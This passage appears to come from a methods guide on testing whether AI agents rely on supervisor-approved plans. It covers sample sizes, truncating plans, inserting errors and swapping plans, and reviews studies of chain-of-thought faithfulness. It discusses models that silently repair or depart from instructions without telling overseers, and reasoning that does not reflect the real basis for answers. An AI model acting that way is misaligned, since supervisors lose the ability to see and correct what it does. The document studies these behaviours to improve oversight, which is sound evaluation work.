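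Repeating only the baseline takes fewer runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes running each baseline three times and judging many single runs of modified agents against the baseline's spread. This assumes that the modification leaves the spread unchanged, which may not hold for plans because a vague plan could make an executor less predictable. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

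### How many runs to make

Suppose the executor ships a replacement in 85% of runs under P, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 75% under P′. The usual choices are a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. The standard formula for comparing two proportions then gives the number of runs per arm, that is, under each plan:

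n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

The tester therefore needs about 250 independent runs per arm. Detecting a fall to 80% would take about 900 per arm, and ten per arm would be plenty to detect a fall from 95% to 10%. Published figures can look much smaller because a single run may cover many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes 9 runs per agent, but each run covers all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

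#### Why repeats of one task are not independent

If the shop only wants to know how its executor handles the cracked kettle, 250 runs per plan from that starting state are enough. They would reveal little about lost parcels or late deliveries. Runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so they are not independent evidence about tasks in general. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, reports running 32 test scenarios five times with the same setup. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

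Let T be the number of tasks, k the number of runs per task under each plan, and τ the standard deviation of the plan's true effect across tasks. Let v be the average chance variance within a task, summed over the two plans. If both plans face the same tasks, the standard error of the average effect is:

SE = √(τ²/T + v/(Tk))

Extra repeats reduce only v/(Tk). If τ is 20 percentage points and each arm has 25 tasks with ten runs each, or 250 runs, the variation between tasks contributes a standard error of 4 points regardless of the number of repeats. Power to detect an average fall from 85% to 75% could be as low as 46%, and even unlimited repeats would raise it only to about 70%. Spreading the same 250 runs over 125 tasks, with two runs each, would give power of at least about 70%.

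#### The task-clustered bootstrap

A task-clustered bootstrap takes this similarity into account when estimating uncertainty. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed data to see how much the estimate moves. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their 265 pairs as follows:

1. Draw 23 tasks at random from the 23 in the experiment, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
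2. Keep all the pairs belonging to each drawn task, across models and repetitions, and average the differences in success.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages as the 90% interval.

Resampling whole tasks makes the interval reflect how much the result depends on which tasks were in the experiment. Resampling the 265 pairs individually would treat up to twelve pairs from the same task as independent evidence, which would usually make the interval too narrow.

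With only 23 tasks, even the clustered interval may be somewhat too narrow. Every resample also includes the same four models, so the interval doesn't reflect how the effect would vary with other executors. Qwen gained 13 points and Kimi lost 1, which suggests that this variation could be large, so a team that changes its executor should run the test again.

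## Removing the plan or cutting it short

The simplest perturbation removes text from the plan. Removing the whole plan gives the removal contrast, R = p(a | P) − p(a | no plan), where P is a plan that calls for action a. Cutting the plan off after each step in turn gives a rough idea of which steps produce the effect.

### Keeping the first k steps

For a plan of n steps, the procedure is:

1. Run the executor many times with the full plan and record the most common outcome, such as which write it attempts first.
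2. Delete everything after step k, for each k from n − 1 down to 0. At k = 0 there is no plan.
3. At each k, either force an answer or let the executor carry on.
4. Plot the share of runs that give the full-plan outcome against k.

A flat curve suggests that the deleted steps had little effect on this outcome. A jump between k = 3 and k = 4 suggests that step 4 mattered. The curve may stay below 100% even at k = n, because runs under the full plan also differ by chance.

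To force an answer, the tester stops the executor's reasoning and asks for its choice immediately. With a reasoning model, the tester usually closes the reasoning section and writes the start of the answer, so the model only has to fill in "replacement" or "refund". In free continuation, the executor reasons, calls tools and finishes the task as usual.

Letting the executor continue freely and forcing it to answer can give very different curves, because an executor that continues freely can write the missing steps itself. Suppose the shop's plan stops after "read the warranty record". The executor might note that the warranty is active, conclude that it should replace the kettle, and ship a new one. The supervisor would learn that deleting step 4 doesn't prevent the shipment, but not whether step 4 influenced the executor when it was present. An executor forced to answer can't write the step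 down, although it may still infer it silently.

Some models keep reasoning even when the tester tries to force an answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, reports that when the reasoning stopped very early, some models continued it in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only the final answer. Even complete reasoning may not reach an answer. In one polynomial problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used its reasoning to recall how to multiply polynomials and left the multiplication for the answer section. A forced answer could be wrong in such a case even with nothing deleted, so the tester should also force the answer in the full-plan runs.

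The tester also has to decide how the shortened plan should end. A plan that stops after "read the order" can look complete, and the executor may treat the missing remedy as an instruction not to offer one. This version tests whether the executor follows a shorter plan. Ending with "steps 3 and 4 to follow" instead tests what the executor does with an unfinished plan, such as guessing the remaining steps or waiting for them.

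### Early answering in 2023

The procedure comes from experiments on models' own reasoning, where it is called early answering. Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each, and cut each one short after every sentence in turn. They then compared the model's most likely answer at each cut with its answer after the complete reasoning.

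They summarized each curve by the area over it (AOC), meaning the area between the curve and the 100% line. If A(k) is the agreement after k of n steps, as a fraction, the trapezoidal rule gives:

AOC ≈ (1/n) × Σₖ [1 − (A(k) + A(k+1))/2], summing over k = 0, …, n − 1

An AOC of 0 means that cutting the reasoning short never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for each length of reasoning and took a weighted average.

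| Task | AOC | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.8 |

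The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks at the bottom, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The model already got 96% of ARC Easy right without reasoning, so there was little left to change. LogiQA shows that a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it, since the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

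Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the k = 0 case to save computation. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. A more capable model can answer more questions directly, so the same text may have less effect on it.

When used to test plans, the AOC mixes up how much the text matters with where the important part is. Suppose the shop's executor always issues a refund by default, and one line of a four-step plan is enough to make it ship a replacement every time. If that line comes last, the agreement is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100%, and the AOC is 0.875. If it comes first, the agreement is 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100%, and the AOC is 0.125. The executor depends completely on the plan in both cases. A tester should therefore report the whole curve, or at least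 the k = 0 result alongside the AOC.

In a companion experiment, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of producing the reasoning. The first was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the model broke the question into subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question. The experiment tested all three on 1,200 questions from four tasks, forcing an answer after each step.

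The area over the curve, this time on a scale of 0 to 100, was 10.8 for ordinary reasoning, 11.7 for subquestions in one text and 20.5 for factored decomposition. Accuracy was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8% respectively. (These areas aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged over reasoning of all lengths.)

The question-and-answer format alone made little difference, but separating the contexts nearly doubled the effect of cutting the text. A likely reason is that a model answering an isolated subquestion can't steer its reply towards a final answer it already favors. Some of the increase could also come from wrong subanswers that changed a correct first guess into a wrong final answer, which would fit the lower accuracy. An approved plan also comes from outside the executor's own reasoning, so it may influence the executor more than text the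 executor wrote for itself, but neither experiment tested this.

### What later work has changed

Models now often reason for hundreds or thousands of tokens, and researchers can track how the answer changes when they cut the reasoning at different points. For *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On math questions with numeric answers, the answer changed about 7 to 14 times per question on average, but only about 1 to 3 times after the researchers filtered out changes that quickly reversed. A single cut can easily land on one of these brief changes, so a tester should check several neighboring cuts before concluding that a step changed the outcome.

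Researchers also disagree about how to measure when a model decides on its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the forced answer first matched the final one. But the first match can be a lucky guess that the model abandons and later returns to, so this measure can date decisions too early. Datta and colleagues avoid this problem by counting from the last change in the forced answer.

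Forced answers can also miss a decision that the model has already made. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations, and with a second model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the second model could tell. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. This supports the earlier suggestion that the effect of cutting text depends on how hard the task is for the model.

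In smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but the forced answers did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this may be because the forcing prompt is off-policy, meaning the model would not have produced that text itself at that point. If so, forcing an answer can make an executor look more dependent on the later steps than it is.

### Measuring the change in log-probability

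Agreement only registers a cut that changes the chosen answer. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a more sensitive score, which they trace to Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. Let q be the task, x₁ to xₙ the steps, and a the answer the model gives with all of them. The score for step i is:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, x₁, …, xₙ) − log p(a | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The score sᵢ is the log-probability of the answer given all the steps, minus its log-probability given only the steps before i. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means that the answer is about twice as probable with step i and everything after it as without them. Because the score covers all the deleted steps together, the tester can compute sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁ to find what step i adds to the steps before it.

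Suppose the tester forces the shop's executor to choose its first write after each cut, with these hypothetical results:

| Steps kept | p(replacement) | Most probable write | Score of the deleted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | Replacement | s₁ = 0.56 |
| 1 (verify identity) | 0.55 | Replacement | s₂ = 0.56 |
| 1–2 (read the order) | 0.60 | Replacement | s₃ = 0.47 |
| 1–3 (read the warranty) | 0.75 | Replacement | s₄ = 0.25 |
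| 1–4 (issue a replacement) | 0.96 | Replacement | – |

The most probable write is always a replacement, so agreement stays at 100% and the AOC is zero. But the plan makes a replacement about 1.7 times as probable. Verifying the customer's identity adds nothing to the score, reading the order adds 0.09, reading the warranty adds 0.22 and the explicit instruction adds 0.25. The warranty step presumably adds so much because it suggests the remedy. However, its contribution depends on the order in which steps are cut. If the tester deleted only the warranty step and kept the instruction, the probability might stay at 0.96.

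Removing a model's reasoning can change its confidence without changing its answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model answered forecasting questions with and without its reasoning. On 67% of test questions, the answer it gave when forced to skip reasoning matched its most common answer when allowed to reason. The reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the leading candidate, an effect that would be missed by comparing only the chosen answers.

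Scores from different kinds of tasks are hard to compare. Swaroop and colleagues tested a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained only to answer accurately. It averaged 3.95 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 0.21 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The scores are logarithms, so these correspond to factors of about 52 and 1.2 in probability. Much of the gap may come from the answer format. A yes-or-no answer that starts at 50% can only double in probability, which limits its score to 0.69, whereas a particular number may start close to zero and can then rise by a much larger factor.

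The score also requires token probabilities, which not every model provider makes available. Even with them, the probability that an executor will eventually issue a refund depends on every tool result before it, so the tester has to estimate it from repeated runs. If none of the runs without the plan contains a refund, the logarithm is undefined. R is still defined in that case, and it stays small when a rare action remains rare. A rise from 0.1% to 1% gives a score of 2.3 but an R of 0.009.

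### Deleting a phase from a bug-fixing plan

Liu and colleagues deleted either the reproduction phase or the validation phase from the plan that SWE-agent was instructed to carry out, then let the agent continue freely. Its work still showed traces of the deleted phases.

When the plan omitted the instruction to reproduce the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced it in some runs, but less consistently than when they had no plan at all. This is good evidence that the shortened plan affected their behavior. The models probably treated the plan as complete and the missing step as one to skip.

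DeepSeek-V3's fidelity fell from 0.99 under the standard plan to between 0.84 and 0.87 when the plan lacked validation. A run that adds one phase to the plan's three scores 0.75, so if validation was the only extra phase, it occurred in roughly 50 to 65% of runs. Some of that apparent validation may be a labeling effect, since a reproduction test that the agent ran late, or reran to check its patch, also counts as validation.

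In 32 cases across the four models, an agent fixed a bug when validation was removed from the plan, after failing in all three runs with the standard plan. Liu and colleagues found that the agents in these cases were still validating their patches.

The researchers concluded that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation phase, which it used to catch and improve wrong patches. Removing the reproduction phase hurt Devstral-small more. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse without validation, a phase it also tended to skip when it had no plan. A supervisor who deletes a doubtful step without replacing it may therefore get worse results than one who gives the agent no plan.

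A drop in success doesn't establish that an agent followed the shortened plan, as DeepSeek-R1's results show. After the reproduction phase was deleted, 349 runs had malformed tool calls. The model wrote the calls as ordinary text, the software rejected them, and the runs ended after repeated errors. An agent that can't call its tools fails whether or not it is trying to follow the plan. The missing phase can't fully explain the errors either, because they were even more common under the plan with all four phases and a closing summary. The other models therefore provide better evidence that incomplete plans do harm.

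### When removal changes nothing

If the executor ships the kettle just as often after the tester deletes step 4, there are at least three possible explanations besides the executor ignoring plans.

One possibility is that something earlier had already settled the choice. Datta and colleagues also gave their models requests that required them to choose one tool from a fixed list. In 87 to 99% of cases, depending on the model, the model chose a tool before any reasoning and kept that choice after every later sentence. On the numeric questions, the answer stayed the same throughout in only 8 to 31% of cases. These models reasoned for themselves about a single choice, without a supervisor's plan, and many of the requests may have made the right tool obvious. Still, the first tool call in a run may be an especially poor place to look for the effect of later plan steps.

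The rest of the plan may also be easy to infer. An executor told to check the order and then the warranty can probably infer the next step. If agreement is low when the tester forces an answer but high when the executor continues freely, the executor is probably inferring the missing steps as it continues. If agreement is high in both cases, the executor either inferred the steps without writing them out or did not need them.

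Finally, the executor may do the same thing by default, which the runs at k = 0 would show. The plan could still be a backup cause, sufficient to produce the shipment if the usual reason for it were absent.

The default also limits how large an effect removal can have, as it does for excess compliance:

R ≤ 1 − p(a | no plan)

If the executor ships a replacement in 95% of runs without a plan, R can be at most 0.05, even if the executor would follow any plan it received. The log-probability score s₁ can't exceed −log p(a | no plan), which is also about 0.05 here. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise from 95% to 100% would take about 150 runs per arm, and detecting a rise to 97% would take about 1,500.

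This limit makes it hard to compare executors by R alone. An executor with weaker habits could have a much larger R simply because it has more room to change.

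## Putting errors into plan steps

Deleting a step has little effect when the executor would have done the same thing anyway. Putting an error into the step avoids this problem if the altered step calls for an action that the executor would almost never take by default. If step 3 of the shop's plan wrongly names the warranty record of last year's toaster and the executor opens that record, it almost certainly did so because of the plan.

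The procedure is:

1. Choose a step that leads to a recognizable action, and write down the action that the error should produce.
2. Replace the step with a plausible mistake of about the same length.
3. Keep the later steps as they are, or have the planner rewrite them to fit the mistake.
4. Run the executor many times under the original plan and the corrupted plan, and compare how often the predicted action occurs.

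If the tester keeps the later steps unchanged, the plans differ in only one step, but the later steps may reveal the error. For example, a plan to check a toaster's warranty and then replace a kettle looks wrong. Rewriting the later steps to match removes the contradiction, but then the tester can't attribute a change in behavior to a single step.

### The adding-mistakes experiments of 2023

Like early answering, this test was first used on models' own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues used a model not trained as an assistant to write a mistaken version of one sentence in the reasoning. They replaced the original sentence with the mistaken one, deleted everything after it, and let the assistant model continue reasoning and answer the question. They judged at least 80% of the mistakes plausible.

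In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The mistaken sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from there and got 6%, which was not among the choices, so it picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues cite this as a case of the model choosing the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have missed the mistake's effect. Plan tests have the same problem when the executor can choose from only a few actions.

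The area over the curve ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA. On all eight tasks, it was larger than when the researchers cut the reasoning short. This may be because a mistake pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas a cut only removes support for the original one. Chance probably contributed too, because the model wrote new reasoning after each mistake, and new reasoning sometimes reaches a different answer even without a mistake. A better comparison would have the model rewrite its reasoning from the same point with the original sentence unchanged.

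Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar test on their three ways of producing reasoning, corrupting three randomly chosen steps in each piece, one at a time. The final answer changed in 9.6% of cases for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 28.7% for subquestions answered in one text, and 33.6% for subquestions answered in separate contexts. The first two methods had looked almost the same when the reasoning was cut short. A model may be less likely to depart from a wrong answer to a subquestion than from a wrong sentence in running text, or the mistakes in the subanswers may have been more serious. Either way, a tester shouldn't assume that cutting and corrupting a plan will rank executors in the same order.

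### When the executor repairs the error

With ordinary reasoning, the answer stayed the same in about 90% of cases. The model may have ignored the corrupted step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. An executor that reads its plan closely can therefore get the same score as one that ignores it.

Let d be the probability that the executor would act on the step if it noticed nothing wrong, and r the probability that it catches the error in those cases. Then:

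p(executor carries out the error) = d(1 − r)

An executor with d = 0.9 and r = 0.6 carries out the error in 36% of runs, as does one with d = 0.36 that never catches an error. The test gives the same result for both, even though the first relies on the plan in 90% of runs and the second in only 36%.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied these repairs directly. They changed a number in a model's correct solution to a math word problem, deleted the rest, and let the model continue. Annotators checked that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through, so a right answer meant the model had recovered.

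They call a recovery faithful when the model identifies the error in its text, and unfaithful when it reaches the right answer without doing so. For plans, these correspond to announced and silent repairs. But the annotators also counted a recovery as faithful when the model redid the calculation or wrote the correct number without comment, so "visible" describes the published figures better than "announced".

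One experiment raised the chosen number by 1 or 101. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome on GSM8K, the set of school math problems.

| Model | Error | Visible recovery | Silent recovery | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 51 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 3 | 65 | 32 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 2 | 88 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 3 | 29 | 68 |
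| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 7 | 72 | 21 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4's extra recoveries were visible, while Claude's and Llama's were mostly silent. Yee and colleagues take such differences as evidence that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

The fall in GPT-4's silent recoveries is weak evidence for this, because a run that recovers visibly can't also recover silently. Among GPT-4's runs without a visible recovery, the share that still reached the right answer rose from 58% to 88%. Claude's results are better evidence, since its silent recoveries rose by 23 percentage points while its visible ones stayed at 2 to 3%.

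Small flaws elsewhere in the text also affected how often the models recovered. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters before the error, Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, and almost all of the recoveries were silent. Careless edits to a plan may therefore prompt repairs that clean edits would not. Telling Claude to notice and fix mistakes raised its visible recoveries from 3% to 16%, so the wording of an executor's instructions could also change the result.

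The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and worked from their own reasoning, so the rates may be quite different for a current executor given a supervisor's plan. But the math problem stayed in the prompt, so the models could recompute the right number, much as a shop's executor can compare the plan with the customer's complaint.

#### Looking for silent repairs in unedited reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for silent repairs in unedited reasoning. They collected answers to math and physics questions from five models and had another model search the correct answers for errors that a later step fixed without comment. The checking model flagged at most 0.12% of the correct answers on GSM8K and 0.4 to 2.1% on MATH, a harder set of problems.

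Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result. They think the flagged cases probably arose because the models had seen the questions in training and remembered the answers. Their evidence is thin because it mainly consists of models recalling problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, which was not part of this experiment.

Arcuschin and colleagues' low rates of silent repair are compatible with Yee and colleagues' high ones. Arcuschin and colleagues counted silent repairs as a share of all correct answers, most of which presumably contained no error to repair, while Yee and colleagues put an error in every run. Silent repair can therefore be common in a test that inserts errors even if it is rare in ordinary use.

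### Requiring a consistent response

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) combined a test for changed answers with a test for silent corrections. A model first answers a question normally. It then gets the same question with a flawed argument inserted at the start of its reasoning, and continues from there. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments and judged which answer each part of the output supported.

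The model's reasoning counts as faithful if it meets both of these criteria:

- **Consistent stance.** In both runs, the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support the same answer, or the model explicitly identifies what was wrong when it changes course. In the second run, this includes any departure from the flawed argument.
- **Causal influence.** The flawed argument changes either the answer that the model's own reasoning supports or the final answer.

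Han and colleagues scored only cases in which the flawed argument supported a different answer from the model's original one. If the two agree, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the argument influenced the model. A plan tester should likewise discard any erroneous step that prescribes what the executor would do anyway.

Han and colleagues ran the benchmark's 7,186 questions on 12 open models, and 49.7% of the cases they scored failed. Pass rates ranged across models from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and across tasks from 24% on code generation to 70% on legal decisions. In most failures, the model's stance was inconsistent after the researchers inserted the flawed argument. Han and colleagues suggest that math and code scored low because the model has to fix a local error before it can finish, which leads to more silent corrections.

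A model that notices the flaw, explains it clearly and returns to its original answer passes the first criterion because it identified the error. It fails the second because its reasoning and answer both support what they supported originally. The definition therefore counts an announced repair as just as unfaithful as a silent one, and some of the low scores on math and code may come from models that caught the mistake and said so. For an approved plan, it would be better to report the two criteria separately, because a supervisor would want to know which kind of repair occurred.

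### Where the error is in the plan

The effect of an error can also depend on its position. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers corrupted one step of a model's reasoning, deleted the later steps, and measured the model's preference for the right answer. Let M be the score (logit) that the model gives the first token of the right answer, minus the highest score it gives any other token. The effect of the error is:

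drop = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

When M_clean is positive, a drop of 100 means that the right answer has lost its entire lead, and a negative value means that its lead has grown. (Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant meant to make models comparable, but it cancels out.)

On GSM8K, the average drop was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, it was 84 for DeepSeek, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, which got 99% of the puzzles right when its reasoning was left intact. In the published example of a corrupted puzzle, "every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "no wumpus is a zumpus". If many of the right answers were "false", the added negation may have pushed Gemma towards them. This is another reason to write down in advance which action an error should produce.

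Ye and colleagues conclude that the effect peaks 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning, after which further steps contribute little. In their table, however, the peak ranges from about 63 to 100%, and it falls between 70 and 85% in only three of the nine combinations of model and task. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the effect peaked at the last step, so the claim about further steps does not apply.

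Deleting the later steps also makes the effect of position hard to interpret, as Ye and colleagues partly acknowledge. An early error removes more of the correct reasoning than a late one. The corrupted step is always the last thing the model reads before answering, and a late step may contain the answer, so a large effect near the end could just mean that the model copies the last line it reads.

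A better way to test whether an error's position in a plan matters is to keep the later steps and put the same kind of error at different steps. The executor has more chances to notice an early error. If step 2 names the wrong order, the order record may show a coffee grinder, and the executor can stop before it ships anything. If the error is in step 4, the executor may act on it without retrieving any more information.

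Repetition can make an error harder to repair. In another experiment by Yee and colleagues, GPT-4 recovered from a wrong number in 95 to 99% of runs when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text, and in 74 to 79% when the error was in the first statement of a calculated result. When the same wrong result appeared twice, GPT-4 recovered in only 26 to 54% of runs. A tester who changes an order number should therefore change it everywhere in the plan.

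### Coding what the executor did

Counting only whether the error reached the action puts very different runs in the same category. A better approach is to assign each run to one of five outcomes. Suppose the shop's plan names the toaster's warranty record in step 3, and 100 hypothetical runs turn out like this:

| Outcome | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the error | Opens the toaster's record | 30 |
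| Flags and repairs it | Points out the mismatch and opens the kettle's record | 25 |
| Repairs it silently | Opens the kettle's record without comment | 30 |
| Stops to ask | Asks the supervisor which item to check | 10 |
| Does something else | Skips the step or makes a tool error | 5 |

The third label is provisional, because an executor that ignored the plan would also open the kettle's record without comment. The estimate of adherence depends heavily on how the tester treats the repairs and questions:

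| Treatment | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only runs that carry out the error | 30/100 | 30% |
| Leave out flagged repairs and questions | 30/65 | 46% |
| Count flagged repairs and questions as using the plan | 65/100 | 65% |
| Leave out all repairs and questions | 30/35 | 86% |
| Count all repairs and questions as using the plan | 95/100 | 95% |

A paper could count every run correctly and report any of these figures as "adherence". The most informative summary gives all the counts and two of the percentages. The executor carried out the error in 30% of runs, and in 65% its actions or writing showed that it had read the step. The estimates that leave out runs are the least reliable, because the corrupted plan influenced which runs the tester left out.

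The tester also needs a rule for late repairs. An executor might open the toaster's record, find that it covers the wrong item, and then open the kettle's. If the tester codes runs by the first relevant action, this one counts as carrying out the error. That is right for a test of dependence, because the plan determined which record the executor opened first. The tester can note the later correction separately.

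An executor that repairs an error may describe the mismatch in its private reasoning but never mention it to the supervisor. The description is good evidence that the executor read the step, but it doesn't help a supervisor who never sees the reasoning. The coding should therefore record where the executor mentioned the error.

Labeling the responses may require human readers. Yee and colleagues could not get a model to label recoveries accurately, so three students did all the labeling. More recently, Han and colleagues found that o3 agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time on whether a model had identified the flaw. Even so, a tester should check a sample by hand, particularly of the silent repairs.

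### Errors the executor cannot detect

An executor can easily catch some errors. If a plan adds $40 for a kettle and $15 for postage but gives the refund as $65, the executor can redo the sum. It can also notice a misstated tool name, one of the edits in the *AgentPerturb* benchmark, if the correct name is in its list of tools. When an executor doesn't carry out a step with an error like these, the tester can't easily tell whether it corrected the error or ignored the plan.

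A wrong but plausible record number avoids most of this ambiguity. Suppose the customer bought the same kettle twice, in orders 20718 and 20781. The complaint doesn't include an order number, and the order tool requires one. The supervisor knows from a photo of the parcel that the cracked kettle came from order 20718, so the approved plan uses that number. The corrupted plan replaces it with 20781.

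The executor cannot detect that the number is wrong, so it has nothing to repair, and r is close to zero. It is also very unlikely to produce 20781 without the plan, so opening that order is strong evidence that it took the number from the plan. The removal contrast can therefore be almost as large as 1. To the executor, the corrupted plan is a reasonable instruction, much like the valid alternatives that a swap uses.

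This only works if nothing reveals the error:

- The wrong number must belong to a real record in the simulated shop, or the tool will return an error message.
- The record must fit the complaint. An order for a coffee grinder would reveal the mistake as soon as the executor opened it.
- The correct number must not appear in the prompt or in any earlier tool result.

Results from both kinds of error can help to separate silent repairs from ignored plans. Suppose the executor acts on the undetectable error in 90% of runs, which gives d ≈ 0.9. In the toaster example, it carried out the detectable error in 30% of runs. From the earlier formula:

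r = 1 − 0.30/0.90 ≈ 0.67

The executor would then have relied on the step in about 90 of the 100 runs. It carried out the error in 30 of these and would have caught it in the other 60. Flagged repairs and questions account for 35 of those 60, so in about 25 of the 30 silent runs the executor would have repaired the error, and in only about five would it have ignored the step. This assumes that the executor relies on both steps equally and that the five other runs had nothing to do with the error. The estimate is rough, but better than assigning all 30 silent runs to one explanation.

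Undetectable errors show only that the executor uses information from the plan when it has no other source, not that it would follow the plan when the plan conflicts with its default behavior. An executor might take every order number from the plan and still ship a replacement when the plan calls for a refund. The test must also run in a simulation, because an executor that passes it will act on the wrong customer record.

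### Whether carrying out an evident mistake is adherence

Suppose the approved plan lists a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle because of a typing error. An executor that pays the $4,000 has followed the plan as written, but hardly any supervisor would say it did what they wanted.

There is still a case for counting this as adherence. The supervisor approved the plan to limit what the executor decides for itself. An executor free to fix mistakes has to decide what counts as one, and it may start "fixing" steps that it merely considers inefficient. It may also lack the information to judge. For example, the supervisor may have wanted the toaster's warranty record because the customer had made a suspicious claim on it last year.

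On the other hand, people write plans to get something done, and approving a plan doesn't mean endorsing its typing errors. If an executor gets full marks for adherence by paying the $4,000 refund, a developer who trains or selects executors for high scores will favor those that pay it. An executor that asks about the amount will score worse, even though it leaves the decision to the supervisor.

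Evident mistakes are therefore a poor basis for an overall adherence score. If an executor carries one out, that is good evidence that its actions depend on the plan, though doing so may not be desirable. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it ignores plans. Evident mistakes are more useful for testing how an executor handles a plan it has reason to doubt. For a read, the executor can usually open the kettle's record and mention the mismatch, since the supervisor can still ask for the toaster's. For a write such as a refund, it should normally ask first. If it silently pays $40 instead, the customer gets the right amount, but the supervisor doesn't learn that the plan was wrong or that the executor departed from it.

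## Swapping in a different valid plan

When an executor doesn't carry out an error in its plan, the tester often can't tell whether it repaired the error or ignored the plan. A swap avoids this problem by comparing the executor's actions under two valid plans that call for different actions. Neither plan contains an error, so the executor has nothing to repair. An executor that follows its plan will change its actions when the plan is swapped, while one that ignores its plan will act the same way under both.

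Because the executor could make the choice itself, a swap also tests whether the plan overrides the executor's default behavior, which a wrong but plausible order number does not test.

### Building a pair of plans

For the cracked kettle, each run can start after the executor has verified the customer's identity but before it has opened either record. Plan A might read: "Open the order record first. Read both records before choosing a remedy." Plan B would be identical except that it puts the warranty record first. A good pair meets these conditions:

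- Both plans start from the same state, with the same complaint, conversation, tools and records.
- The plans share all their text except one span of about the same length and style.
- The shop's rules allow either order, and both reads are useful. Otherwise the executor may have a good reason to disobey one of the plans.
- Neither read depends on the other or makes it unnecessary.

Li and colleagues built pairs like this for 160 tasks: 96 in retail, 28 in airline customer service and 36 from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated travel, office and banking work. In AgentDojo, 19 of 20 travel tasks qualified, but only 4 of 40 tasks involving email, documents and calendars and 2 of 16 banking tasks did. The results therefore describe tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order.

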